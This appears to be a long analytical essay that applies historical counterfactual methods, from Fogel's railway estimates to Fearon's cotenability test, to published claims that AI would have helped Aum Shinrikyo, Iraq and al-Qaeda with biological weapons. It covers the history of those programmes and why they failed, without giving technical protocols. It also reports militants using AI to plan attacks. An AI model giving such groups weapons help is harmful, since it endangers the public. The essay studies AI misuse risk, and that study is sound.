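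To measure the railways' contribution, Fogel took the farm products that went from the main markets of the Midwest to those of the East and South in 1890. He compared the actual cost of moving them with the cost of moving exactly the same goods between the same places without railways. He called the difference the "social saving". Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a review of the method, expresses it as

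$$S = (P_0 - P_1) \times Q_1$$

where P₀ is the price of transport without the new technology, P₁ is the price with it, and Q₁ is the quantity that people shipped once they had it.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the trains. Carrying a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by train. Fogel estimated that 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn travelled an average of 900 miles, so moving them by wagon would have cost about $2.9 billion more. Adding livestock and the cost of roads brought the loss to roughly $4 billion, more than a third of the country's gross national product (GNP).

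But the goods could also have gone by water. All the Midwestern markets in the study were on navigable waterways, as were 39 of the 43 most important destinations, counting seven on waterways that had fallen out of use. Water rates per mile were lower than rail rates, though boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not run for five months of the year. Leunig reports that Fogel put the loss at about 1% of national income with water as the main substitute. Both calculations covered the same technology, year and type of goods, but changing the baseline reduced the estimated loss more than thirtyfold.

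Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, added shorter journeys, such as those from farms to the nearest market. For these, he let his imagined America adapt. According to Leunig, he studied the terrain as a canal engineer would and proposed 37 more canals, totalling 5,000 miles. He also assumed better roads and let farmers abandon land that was too far from water. Such adjustments reduced the loss on short-distance farm traffic to as low as 0.8% of GNP.

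Even without those adjustments, Fogel's total is small for something supposedly indispensable. Leunig gives it as no more than 4.7% of GNP in 1890, with a rough allowance for other freight but none for passengers. An obituary, *In Memoriam: Robert W. Fogel*, puts it at 6 to 7%.

Fogel knew that his method overstated the loss from doing without railways. Farmers could have grown more food near the eastern cities, but he kept every shipment as it was. Because he was arguing that the loss was small, overstating it only made his test stricter. The same overstatement would have undermined an argument that railways mattered a great deal. Similarly, a writer who gives a failed group a faultless chatbot, keeps every other fact favourable and concludes that the group would have succeeded has described the most that AI could have added, which is poor evidence that it would have added much.

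Fogel also had an easier task in one respect. He removed a technology that people had used for decades, and its main substitutes were still operating in 1890 at published rates. Someone who puts AI into 1990 is adding a technology that nobody used then, so records from the time contain no data on its performance.

### Elster's objection

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) sets out the social theorist Jon Elster's argument for doubting that anyone could legitimately imagine America without railways. Without railways, Americans might have invented the internal combustion engine sooner, and lorries could then have replaced many of the wagons. Judging whether the engine would have come sooner requires a theory of how inventions come about. But a theory strong enough to do that would probably also show that the railways had to appear when they did, which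 would rule out the counterfactual. Elster called this the "scissors problem", because better theories permit fewer counterfactuals.

The same difficulty arises if we imagine a chatbot in 1990. To work out whether the police would also have had chatbots, and how they would have used them, we need a theory of how such technology develops and spreads, but a good theory would imply that nobody could have had a chatbot in 1990.

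Fearon replies that an event can be unavoidable because of earlier causes and still be a cause of something else. He thinks the proper test is cotenability, which requires that changing the event would not also have changed other things that affected the outcome. Elster knew of this requirement, which he called "compossibility", but Fearon thinks he confused it with whether the event could have been different.

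In Fearon's example, Stephen Van Evera argued that the First World War would have been very unlikely if European leaders had not overrated the advantages of attacking. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies might have been unable to protect their allies, which could have led to war by another route. Sagan identified something else that would have changed and explained how it might have affected the result, rather than objecting that the leaders were bound to believe what they did.

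By this standard, a critic can't refute a rewrite just by pointing out that nobody had chatbots in 1990. It is a better objection that the police would have had them too, but the critic still has to show that this would have made a difference. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single decision, to meet the standard more often than large ones, such as nationalism. A general-purpose technology is a large cause, at least if many people have it.

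Fogel's critics showed that many other things can change. Leunig describes Paul David's argument that cheap transport let other industries grow and cut their own costs, which might have made the total benefit ten times Fogel's estimate. David named no such industries, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, which depended on fast, reliable deliveries across the country and had a 786-page catalogue in 1897.

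Two other critics, Boyd and Walton, found an error in the opposite direction. People would have shipped and travelled less if transport had cost more, so multiplying the price difference by the railway-era quantity overstates the benefit. Fogel accepted this in 1979 and calculated that a reasonable allowance for it would cut his figure for farm goods by 28%.

Leunig shows that the error from holding everything else fixed grows with the importance of the invention. If halving a price doubles demand, the social saving of a technology that halves the price is about 1.4 times its true benefit to users. For a technology that cuts the price to a tenth, the social saving is nearly four times the true benefit.

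In *Counterfactuals and the New Economic History* (1980), the economic historian Stanley Engerman replied to Elster that the two sides disagreed little in principle, and that much of the recent controversy was about facts and magnitudes. Later work on the railways supports him. *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* (Swisher, 2017) estimates the output America would have lost between 1830 and 1861 without the ability to build railways. Fogel had drawn his extra canals himself, but Swisher models how a canal network would have developed if its builders were seeking profit. An economist can therefore calculate some of the changes that Elster thought too difficult to discuss. A similar model of a secret group and the police looking for it would have far less data to use.

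Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that philosophers have worried too much about antecedents and too little about tracing what follows from them. Virmajoki recommends thinking of the antecedent as an intervention, a change from outside that affects the outcome only through the cause in question. For example, it may be true that if a barometer's reading had dropped, a storm would have come, because falling air pressure produces both. But this is misleading about what barometers do, since moving the needle can't bring on a storm.

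On this view, a writer may let a chatbot appear in 1990 without explaining where it came from, because the question is only what it would have done for the people who had it. This is a good answer to the objection that a chatbot could not have existed in 1990, but the writer still has the harder job of showing that those people would have used it and that its help would have been enough.

### Moving the group into the present

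A writer can avoid the problem that the past lacked the computers AI needs by imagining a similar group today. The model is then a real product that people can test. Its training data may include accounts of Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes, but other people may have read them too, and the accounts would still exist if the imagined group succeeded.

The barometer problem applies here too, because other things changed in the years when chatbots appeared. A present-day group has internet search and cheaper equipment, and it faces different policing and new checks on what it can buy. Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that leading DNA synthesis companies were already screening orders voluntarily, and he wanted governments to make screening mandatory. If an imagined present-day group succeeds where a real one failed in the 1990s, any of these differences could be the reason.

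The washing machine makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose that in 1990, 10 of every 100 people could mend one that would not drain. Today 40 of every 100 can do it with a search engine and repair videos, and 50 can do it with a chatbot as well. Let P be the success rate in the past, N the rate now without AI, and N₊ the rate now with it. Then

$$N_+ - P = (N_+ - N) + (N - P)$$

or 40 = 10 + 30. Someone who compares today's chatbot user with the person of 1990 finds a gain of 40 people in every 100, but AI accounts for only 10 of them. As a ratio, the gain looks like 5 when the uplift is 1.25.

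Comparing with the past can also understate AI's effect. If manufacturers now seal their machines, perhaps only 5 people in 100 can mend one without a chatbot and 10 with it. A comparison with 1990 would then show no gain, even though the chatbot had doubled the success rate.

The fair comparison is between a present-day group with AI and the same group without it. The historical failure cannot serve as the case without AI, because it also happened without everything else that has appeared since. A modern group without AI might succeed using a search engine alone, or the police might catch it much sooner.

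A writer also can't move the original group to the present unchanged. Its members would have grown up with the internet, and some of today's laws and police practices exist because of the Tokyo subway attack. If that attack remains in the past, this is a second group, and the authorities know what to look for. If it hasn't happened, the writer has to remove the precautions that followed it. The incident can still suggest what sort of people might try such an attack, how much money they might have and how secrecy would hamper them, but its outcome is no longer evidence of how they would do without AI.

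### Which AI, and compared with what?

The question of what would have happened if "they had AI" also has no single answer, because the phrase can mean too many things. Virmajoki gives the example of Arthur Eddington, the British astronomer whose 1919 measurements of starlight bending around the sun helped make Einstein famous. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reunite British and German scientists after the war. Would anyone have made those measurements in 1919 if he had not been a Quaker? The answer may depend on whether we imagine him with a different religion or without any faith in humanity.

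Sandbrink is more precise than many writers, since he names ChatGPT and dates his test to June 2023. But OpenAI then offered ChatGPT with more than one underlying model, and he does not say which he means. His later remark about an "AI lab assistant" concerns a more capable kind of system, one that could give tailored instructions and perhaps produce images and video, but he gives no date for it. He also uses the general term "LLMs" (large language models) when he suggests that they might have helped both a food microbiologist working for al-Qaeda and the staff of Iraq's state programme, although these people had very different training and resources.

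| What the claim should specify | Sandbrink's chatbot example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT, version not given | Different versions have different abilities |
| Date | June 2023 | Companies keep replacing and changing their models |
| Safeguards | Not discussed for the test | A model may know an answer and refuse to give it |
| User | A virologist with a doctorate | A specialist and a novice need different help |
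| Baseline | None given for the scientist; internet search for future studies | The scientist of the 1990s had no modern search engine |

The baseline is easy to miss because the discussion moves between two periods. Sandbrink explains how chatbots improve on search engines, then turns to a scientist whose alternatives were books, papers and colleagues. A good search engine would also have improved on those, so some of the help the example credits to the chatbot might have come from any modern source of information.

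The date matters more with every new generation of models. The ChatGPT of June 2023 mainly answered questions in text. Sandbrink noted that models of the time still invented false information, and he expected systems that could do scientific work with little human input to come in the longer term. By late 2026, the leading models work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

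A test from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of the most that a current model could do. A newer model could also know more than the old ChatGPT but tell an attacker less, because companies try to stop their models from assisting with weapons. A writer has to specify whether the imagined group has the public version, with its safeguards, or one that answers everything. Sandbrink's diagram summarising the possible effects of AI assumes that developers have deployed no safeguards.

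The claim that "AI" would have helped is too vague for any test to count against it. A defender can dismiss one model's bad advice by saying the next model will do better, or treat another's good advice as confirmation even if the writer originally had a much weaker system in mind. Others can check the claim if it specifies a model, a date, a kind of user and a baseline. These details also let readers see when the claim is out of date, as happened soon after a test made in June 2023.

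### What an impossible antecedent is good for

Lebow defends miracle counterfactuals for purposes besides moral provocation. They can help build and test theories. Someone who believes Europe became militarily strong because no single power dominated it has to consider what Europe would have been like under one ruler. Miracle counterfactuals can also help people judge policies. No American state is likely to abolish divorce, but imagining that one had might improve the debate over whether stricter divorce laws keep families together. Levy adds that such exercises can expose inconsistencies, because a person who accepts an interpretation of history but rejects something that follows from it has to revise one of those views.

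Imagining a chatbot in 1990 can help test an explanation of why a group failed. Someone who believes the group failed only because it lacked a piece of knowledge should also accept that it would have succeeded with a chatbot that supplied that knowledge in a form the group would use. If that conclusion seems too strong to them, they probably suspect the failure had other causes.

Lebow's purposes do not include measuring how much a technology would have changed a particular event, and Levy wants a realistic antecedent for any explanation of a single episode. Fogel's work shows that measurement can still be possible with an unrealistic antecedent. An America without railways would have required a very different history of engineering, but his calculation does not depend on explaining that history. However, he used recorded freight rates and tonnages to estimate the railways' value to a whole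 economy over a year, not the outcome of a single journey. A rewritten incident concerns one group, and nobody in the original incident used AI, so any number for the AI's contribution has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of present-day people using present-day models.

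## Would AI have changed the outcome for Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it was an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its members tried to make and release botulinum toxin in 1990, anthrax from 1992, and the toxin again in 1993. They sprayed large amounts of liquid in and around Tokyo but apparently harmed no one. The cult's attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people in total, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Counts for the subway attack alone range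 from 12 deaths in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a profile by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), to 14 in Transformer.

Several writers have since asked what this cult, or a similar group, could have done with AI. Their answers differ considerably in strength.

### The published claims

The two remarks discussed earlier from Sandbrink's paper both concern the cult's lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, but Sandbrink hedges only the first. He calls Endo's misunderstanding "one hypothesised factor" in the failure and mentions that there were others. He describes Endo's failure at a technical step that an AI lab assistant might have helped with as "a key reason" why the anthrax programme failed, without suggesting that anyone doubts it.

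Sandbrink put the idea to a wider audience in an article for the news site Vox, also in 2023. He calls the missing knowledge "one possible factor" and says it is unclear whether the cult had even obtained a harmful form of the bacterium. With modern AI, he writes, the cult "might not have made this and other mistakes". He then asks whether, if the cult had had ChatGPT, people would remember the 1990 attacks as "possibly the worst bioterrorism event in history". This is the most severe outcome in any of the rewrites. Posing it as a question doesn't commit him to an answer, but he doesn't explain how a group gets from avoiding some mistakes to killing people on that scale.

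The article's headline was "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". Editors usually write headlines, but Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted these words as an Oxford researcher's claim. The trade publication Science|Business was more careful and said that Sandbrink was speculating, but it still reported that with an AI assistant "the group might have been much more successful", when Sandbrink had written only about Endo and one step.

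RAND published two reports on an exercise in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. The earlier one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), gave preliminary findings and left the practical effect of AI to future research. Mouton, Lucas and Guest write that past attacks which failed for lack of information "might succeed" in a world where AI tools can supply all of it. Fischer-Lauder (2023) quotes this sentence in *How AI Could Help Plan and Execute a Biological Attack* and gives Aum Shinrikyo as the example. The claim is hard to dispute because it covers only attacks that failed for that reason and assumes an AI that supplies all the missing information. It is harder to show that Aum Shinrikyo's attacks failed for lack of information.

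*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) assumes that attempts such as Aum Shinrikyo's "failed because of a lack of understanding of the bacterium". It makes a weaker claim about AI, that there is "concern" it could bridge such gaps. It also says that the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with botulinum toxin. Bleek mentions an unsuccessful attack of that kind on a subway station, but the attack most readers will think of used sarin.

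*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, starts from the sarin attack. It describes a cult with "limited expertise" that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, then states, with "could" as the only qualification, that "with AI assistance, similar groups could achieve far more devastating results." The help it goes on to describe mostly concerns lethal pathogens, although the attack was chemical. It doesn't mention that the cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, which is a much closer precedent for the attacks it warns about.

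Transformer's suggestion that "maybe" the cult would have bungled the subway attack less with today's AI is about planning, not science. It follows a remark by David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on such risks, that the cult's members "didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how". Supporting the claim therefore requires a theory of why the subway attack killed as few people as it did, but not of why the biological programme failed.

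### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what is known about the biological programme comes from one project, led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The CNAS report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, and a second edition (2012) added new analysis. Bleek writes that some of those interviewed were on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. Bleek discloses that he worked on the early stages of the project, so his review is not a fully independent check on it.

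This is far better than the evidence on most secret weapons programmes. But the witnesses were recalling events from 15 or 20 years earlier, and there was often nothing to check their memories against. In 1993 the police collected samples after neighbours complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings, but no one tested them until after the subway attack. Even the date of the first spraying is unsettled. Bleek puts it in early 1990 and Sandbrink in the summer.

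In the summary reprinted by Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig and colleagues describe even a retrospective assessment as "difficult and burdened with gaps and uncertainties". Some accounts from before their project are less reliable. Leitenberg (1999) subtitled his article, *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, "A case study in the serial propagation ...".

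Bleek calls the causes of the failure "somewhat ambiguous". The table separates what witnesses or physical evidence support from what later writers have inferred.

| Suggested cause | Evidence for it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The cult never had a harmful strain | Cult members exposed to the material did not fall ill, and mice showed no effects from the toxin product; police samples from the anthrax programme match a harmless strain, though some birds and pets apparently died after one release, for unknown reasons | Strong for anthrax; Bleek's likeliest explanation for the toxin |
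| Endo misunderstood a basic point about the toxin | Sandbrink cites a 2014 book | Conjecture; Bleek does not list it among the possible causes |
| Endo had trained in the wrong speciality | His education | Documented, though its effect is an inference |
| Production was crude and contaminated | Members' recollections | Fairly firm, but nobody knows how much difference it made |
| The cult dispersed its material badly | Members' recollections | Fairly firm, but Bleek thinks it unnecessary to explain the failure |
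| Secrecy and hierarchy left the wrong people in charge | Interviews with former leaders | A judgement by Danzig and colleagues |
| Fear of the police interrupted the work | A key member said the cult dismantled its facilities after arrests in 1990 | Fairly firm for that episode |

The best-supported cause of failure, at least in the anthrax programme, is that the material was harmless. Bleek reports several possible reasons why the cult had harmless material. It may have been a clerical error or some other mistake. Some analysts have suggested that the release was only a trial run, and others that someone sabotaged the work. Danzig and colleagues think the cult may have acquired the strain knowingly and planned to make it dangerous. Two key members of the cult said that those involved did know what they had.

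How much a chatbot would have helped depends on which of these accounts is right. If someone sabotaged the programme, or if the release was a rehearsal, the failure had little to do with missing information. If the members knew that their material was harmless, their problem was that they couldn't change it. Sandbrink's "key reason" assumes this last account. Bleek finds it plausible "if still speculative", so Sandbrink's less hedged remark depends on disputed history.

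### Was missing knowledge decisive?

The linking principle behind most of these rewrites is that a lack of knowledge stopped the cult. This claim does not fully meet the demand for clarity, because the writers mean different things by knowledge. Sandbrink first means a particular fact, and later the ability to troubleshoot. Mouton and colleagues write of "information" in one report and "understanding" in the next. At the launch of his report, Danzig spoke of needing "a hands-on feel" for the work. A chatbot can state a fact in seconds, but specialists disagree about whether it can give someone a feel for laboratory work.

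The outcome needs to be just as clear. "Missing knowledge was decisive" could mean that with the knowledge the cult would have avoided one error, made a working weapon, or killed many people. Evidence that it would have avoided one error is poor evidence that it would have killed many people.

Giving the cult a chatbot in 1990 breaks the minimal-rewrite rule, as already discussed. A much smaller change, enough to test the diagnosis, is to suppose that Endo had known the fact Sandbrink says he missed. Endo had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before his doctoral work in virology, and another senior member of the cult was a medical doctor, so they could have found a basic point about a well-known bacterium in a library. If they never looked, a chatbot would probably have had to raise the point unprompted.

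The greatest difficulty is that Bleek considers the failure overdetermined. He thinks the cult probably failed to obtain harmful material, and would probably have struggled to grow it otherwise. Even if the cult had done both, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude methods would have made few other people ill, if any. If he is right, removing one obstacle would have brought the cult to the next, and even good odds at each step can multiply to poor odds overall.

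Bleek's argument is persuasive, but it is also counterfactual. Nobody saw the cult try to produce or spread a harmful strain, so he has to infer how that would have gone from the way it handled a harmless one. The inference is reasonable because the cult's methods were crude regardless of the strain. But the cult may have done badly at several stages for the same reason, that nobody in it really knew how to work with bacteria. If so, an adviser who made up for that weakness could have removed several obstacles at once. A defender of the rewrites can fairly say that a capable AI system would be that sort of adviser, though the ChatGPT of June 2023 probably was not.

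Impatience might equally have been the shared cause. According to Bleek, the cult had a short attention span when buying weapons and gave little thought to technical problems, and he sees the same habits in its biological work. Better information would do less to correct those habits. It is unclear from the interviews which weakness mattered more.

Persistence also counts in favour of the rewrites. A group that keeps trying can fix its problems one at a time, so an overdetermined failure in one attempt does not show that it would have failed after many. Danzig and colleagues stress that the cult kept returning to these weapons, and that serious failures came before or alongside its successes. Faster troubleshooting might help such a group a lot. But the cult spent years on biological weapons without getting much closer, and it ended up killing people with chemical ones.

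Theory gives some support to the idea that Aum's problem was a lack of expertise. Bleek takes the case to show the importance of specialised tacit knowledge in work with living organisms, and Danzig contrasted such work with chemistry, where people with the right training can "follow the recipe". But this supports the claim that Aum lacked skill more than the claim that it lacked information. Bleek counts only two known cases in which anyone other than a state tried to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Two cases are too few to estimate how often missing knowledge stops a group.

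The principle does better on projectability, because people can test whether access to a chatbot improves attack plans. Mouton and colleagues gave twelve teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a language model. Experts scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Mouton and colleagues attribute Aum Shinrikyo's failure to a lack of understanding, but they found no sign that the chatbots of summer 2023 would have helped such a group to plan.

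That result is no longer a guide to what AI can do. The study was small, the models are several generations old, and written plans don't test laboratory skill. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some advanced systems already exceeded expert performance on many virology tests. This progress strengthens one half of the linking principle, that AI could supply expert knowledge. The evidence for the other half, that Aum Shinrikyo failed because it lacked such knowledge, is still the same interviews and samples as in 2012.

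### Protocols and tailored help

Sandbrink himself reports that Endo failed at his technical step "despite access to relevant protocols". Of the facts he reports, this one counts most against the view that the cult lacked information. If Endo had written instructions and still failed, more of them would not obviously have helped.

Sandbrink answers that an AI lab assistant, unlike a document, can give "tailored instructions and help with troubleshooting". This is a good reply, but it changes the diagnosis of the cult's problem from a lack of information in the ordinary sense to Endo's inability to turn the information he had into results.

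Whether AI could have solved that problem depends on what kind of tacit knowledge Endo was missing. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and he expects AI assistants to leave it largely unchanged. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people rarely write down but could. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining the expertise of people in different fields. He thinks AI could help with the last two. These distinctions let a writer say precisely what an AI system is supposed to add, but no published account shows which kind Endo lacked. As a virologist working with bacteria, Endo could have lacked all three.

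Advice of any kind may also not have been enough. Bleek writes that no concrete evidence shows the cult had everything the task required, and that the task was almost certainly beyond its members. He was judging them without AI, so a defender of Sandbrink can answer that AI would have made them more capable. But if the cult lacked something physical that the task required, even perfect instructions would not have supplied it.

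### Would the leaders have listened?

A rewrite that gives the cult correct advice normally leaves the cult's leaders unchanged. Cotenability requires asking whether those same leaders would have looked for such advice and acted on it.

Aum's leaders had some correct information and ignored it. Before the first spraying in 1990, the cult tested its product on mice, which showed no ill effects. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the material, nearly drowned and did not get sick. The cult released it anyway. In 1993 it began mass-producing material for its anthrax programme without evidence that it had a harmful strain. In these cases the cult's own results already indicated that the weapon didn't work, so the problem wasn't that nobody could tell the leaders.

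The cult's structure made such mistakes likely. According to the news item on the CNAS site, leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. Danzig and colleagues found that the hierarchy made it easy to start and fund programmes but gave power to some people badly placed to judge them. Rosenau (2001) goes further in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, arguing that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere does not encourage the scientific judgement such weapons need. Some members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for writings about machines that cause earthquakes. Asahara concluded from the biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, so it is unclear whether he would have trusted a chatbot built by an American company.

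This is the same problem as in Lebow's example of Nixon and the Cuban missiles. The beliefs that led Aum to attempt mass murder were closely tied to the habits that made it bad at science, so a writer can't simply keep the beliefs and replace the habits with the patience of good scientists.

Still, the argument that the leaders were to blame is incomplete. The same organisation produced several chemical agents and killed people with one of them, so at least some of its members could follow sound technical advice and the leadership could use the results. Danzig and colleagues also found that secrecy limited the skills the programmes could draw on. A chatbot would have offered some expertise without letting an outsider into the secret, although the company running it might have noticed the questions. Endo could also have consulted it privately, without admitting to Asahara that anything was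 wrong.

Some present-day militants ask AI for help. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), cites interviews by Antonia Juelich with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Their accounts make it more believable that a modern group would seek such advice, but they are not evidence that one with Aum Shinrikyo's leadership would accept an unwelcome answer.

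### The cult as reassurance

Bergen draws the opposite lesson from the cult's history. He writes that Aum Shinrikyo recruited some of Japan's brightest young people and had hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, yet killed "only the relatively small number of 13 people" in a crowded, enclosed subway. He concludes that the barriers to building true weapons of mass destruction were too high even for terrorists with real scientific knowledge and a great deal of money.

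Hendrycks and colleagues take the attack as showing how much a group with limited expertise could do, while Bergen takes the same attack, with the same death toll, as showing that a group of scientists could do little. Neither description is plainly wrong, because the cult's members were well educated by most standards but, in biology at least, poorly prepared for the work they had chosen. Each reading depends on which of these facts the writer emphasises, so the attack itself gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

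Bergen uses his history to argue that Bush administration officials overrated the threat after 2001. He also argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier groups could not. Anyone who uses his history as reassurance about AI therefore has to defend the claim that the cult would have fallen short even with AI, and that claim has to meet the same tests as Sandbrink's.

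It has several of the same weaknesses. A death toll is a poor measure of how high the barriers were, because it also reflects how the attackers carried out their plan. Danzig and colleagues concluded that the cult's chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. If Manheim is right that its members never worked out where and how to release the sarin, the toll reflects their planning as much as what their scientists could make. Transformer's "maybe" depends on that possibility. Neither Manheim nor Bergen considers every other reason for a low toll, so neither has shown that his own explanation is right.

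Bergen also argues from the chemical attack and does not discuss the biological programme, which would better support a sceptical argument. Rosenau used that programme to argue in 2001 that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than people often suggest. But if, as he explained, cult-like organisations are the "least suited" to such work, Aum's failure is weak evidence about better-run groups.

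Bleek attributes the cult's failure about equally to its "often bungling approach" and to the difficulty of the task. He thinks future groups may be less inept, in which case the cult's failure is less reassuring. Danzig and colleagues similarly warn that failures may be less a comfort than a sign of activity that could eventually succeed.

A sceptic can reply that the bungling was partly a result of planning mass murder, which forces groups to work in secret and avoid the police. This cuts them off from skilled help and makes them abandon work at short notice. Even lax policing did a lot to disrupt Aum Shinrikyo. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist organisations to face the same trade-off between secrecy and skill, and expect hierarchy to distort their programmes too. The argument is strong because it rests on conditions that most such groups share and not on Asahara's eccentricities.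 But it is weaker if an AI system can supply some of the skill that groups couldn't otherwise get while working in secret, so it can't by itself show that AI would have made no difference.

The case refutes the idea that money, scientific degrees and determination are enough. But a single example can't show how often a group with all three would fail, let alone how often it would fail with AI.

### Which claims survive

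The published sentences hold up to different degrees, partly because some of their authors claimed much less than others.

| Claim | Strongest use it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbrink: a chatbot could have provided helpful information | Illustration | The point about chatbots stands even if the history is wrong |
| Sandbrink: Endo "might have succeeded" with an AI lab assistant | Hypothesis | Others can test tailored help; what Endo attempted is disputed |
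| Sandbrink in Vox: the cult might have avoided "this and other mistakes" | Hypothesis | It concerns errors and not the final outcome |
| Sandbrink in Vox: would it have been the worst bioterrorism event? | Neither; it is a question | It passes over every obstacle after the mistakes |
| Mouton and colleagues (2023): attacks that failed for lack of information might succeed | Hypothesis | Sound as a conditional, but the link to this cult is unproven |
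| Mouton and colleagues (2024): the cult failed for lack of understanding | Hypothesis about the past | It presents one possible cause as the only one |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: similar groups could do far worse | Illustration | The chemical attack is weak support for a claim about pathogens |
| Transformer: "maybe" the cult would not have bungled the subway attack | Hypothesis | The weapon existed, but other causes of the low toll are possible |
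| Bergen: funded scientists still fell short | Illustration | One case shows that resources are not enough, and no more |

The sentence from the 2024 RAND report most needs correction, but the correction is small. The sentence would have been well supported if it had claimed only that a lack of understanding "may have contributed" to the failure.

None of the claims can serve as an estimate of uplift. No author gives a probability that the cult would have succeeded with AI, or compares it with the chance that the same people would have succeeded by making better use of a library. Sandbrink's question in Vox suggests how large a disaster could have been, but not how much AI would have contributed to it. An estimate would need some figure for how likely it was that Endo would have asked the right question and Asahara would have accepted the answer, and the surviving members' recollections don't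 provide one.

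## Do other incidents support firmer conclusions?

Sandbrink covers two other biological weapons programmes in one sentence. He suggests that language models might have helped al-Qaeda's lead scientist learn about anthrax and other agents, and could have taught Iraq's researchers a step that would have made their anthrax more dangerous. Both suggestions assume that these people lacked information, but the published histories mostly give other reasons for their failure.

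### Iraq's state programme

For historical evidence, Sandbrink cites *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes. She compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's, and argues that documents, materials and equipment are the easier part. She thinks programmes struggle because they can't build up skill and share it among the people who need it. She had argued in an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), that even gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success.

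Four scholars review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). According to Philip Egert's summary, the book attributes the Iraqi and South African failures to choosing people for loyalty over scientific ability, decisions distorted by fear and violence, poor organisation caused by the need to avoid detection, and ignorant or deluded political leaders. Jacques Hymans notes that Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced professional scientists with Ba'ath Party loyalists. The staff had good reason to be afraid, since four senior managers went to prison in 1984 for making too little progress, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* (1998).

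The research itself went better than this might suggest. The Iraq Survey Group, which looked for such weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq's bacterial and toxin agents were "adequately researched and developed" by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. For the step in Sandbrink's example, the clearest documented obstacle is equipment. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna note in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009) that Iraq tried and failed in 1989 and 1990 to import a machine, adapt others and build its own. Iraq may also have lacked the knowledge to build one, but Sandbrink's sentence is about instructions for the step itself.

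Sandbrink has some support from another reviewer, Alex Spelling, who lists a lack of expertise among the things that undermined the Iraqi programme. An AI system might have supplied some of that expertise. But the regime had chosen to drive out experts, which raises the same cotenability problem as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did. Managers who could go to prison for slow progress also had reason to hide bad news, including any that came from an AI system.

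Elsewhere in the paper, Sandbrink says that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited Iraq's programme. He also thinks Iraq never used its biological weapons because it was unsure how well they would work and feared retaliation. The neglected possibility is therefore that Iraq would have had more dangerous anthrax and still not used it. A better weapon might have reduced the uncertainty, though not the fear of retaliation.

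The case for blaming organisation also has gaps. Hymans complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success, so readers can't tell how far to rely on the barriers she describes. He also asks how the Soviet Union accomplished anything if its programme was as badly run as she argues. His most worrying point is that armies want weapons they can aim and control, while a weapon that only has to kill many people may be easier to make. If so, judging by the troubles of state programmes may overstate the difficulties facing a terrorist group.

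Still, nothing in this history shows that missing information was the decisive cause. Sandbrink's remark about Iraq illustrates a kind of help AI might give, but it is weak evidence that Iraq's programme would have ended differently with it.

### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

The al-Qaeda scientist in Sandbrink's example is Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who specialised in food production. Pita and Gunaratna reconstruct his work from documents found in Afghanistan and interviews with intelligence officers. Al-Qaeda's leaders started a chemical and biological programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. One of them, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had read most of a book on the subject and wanted various scientific articles, but he wrote that looking for a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

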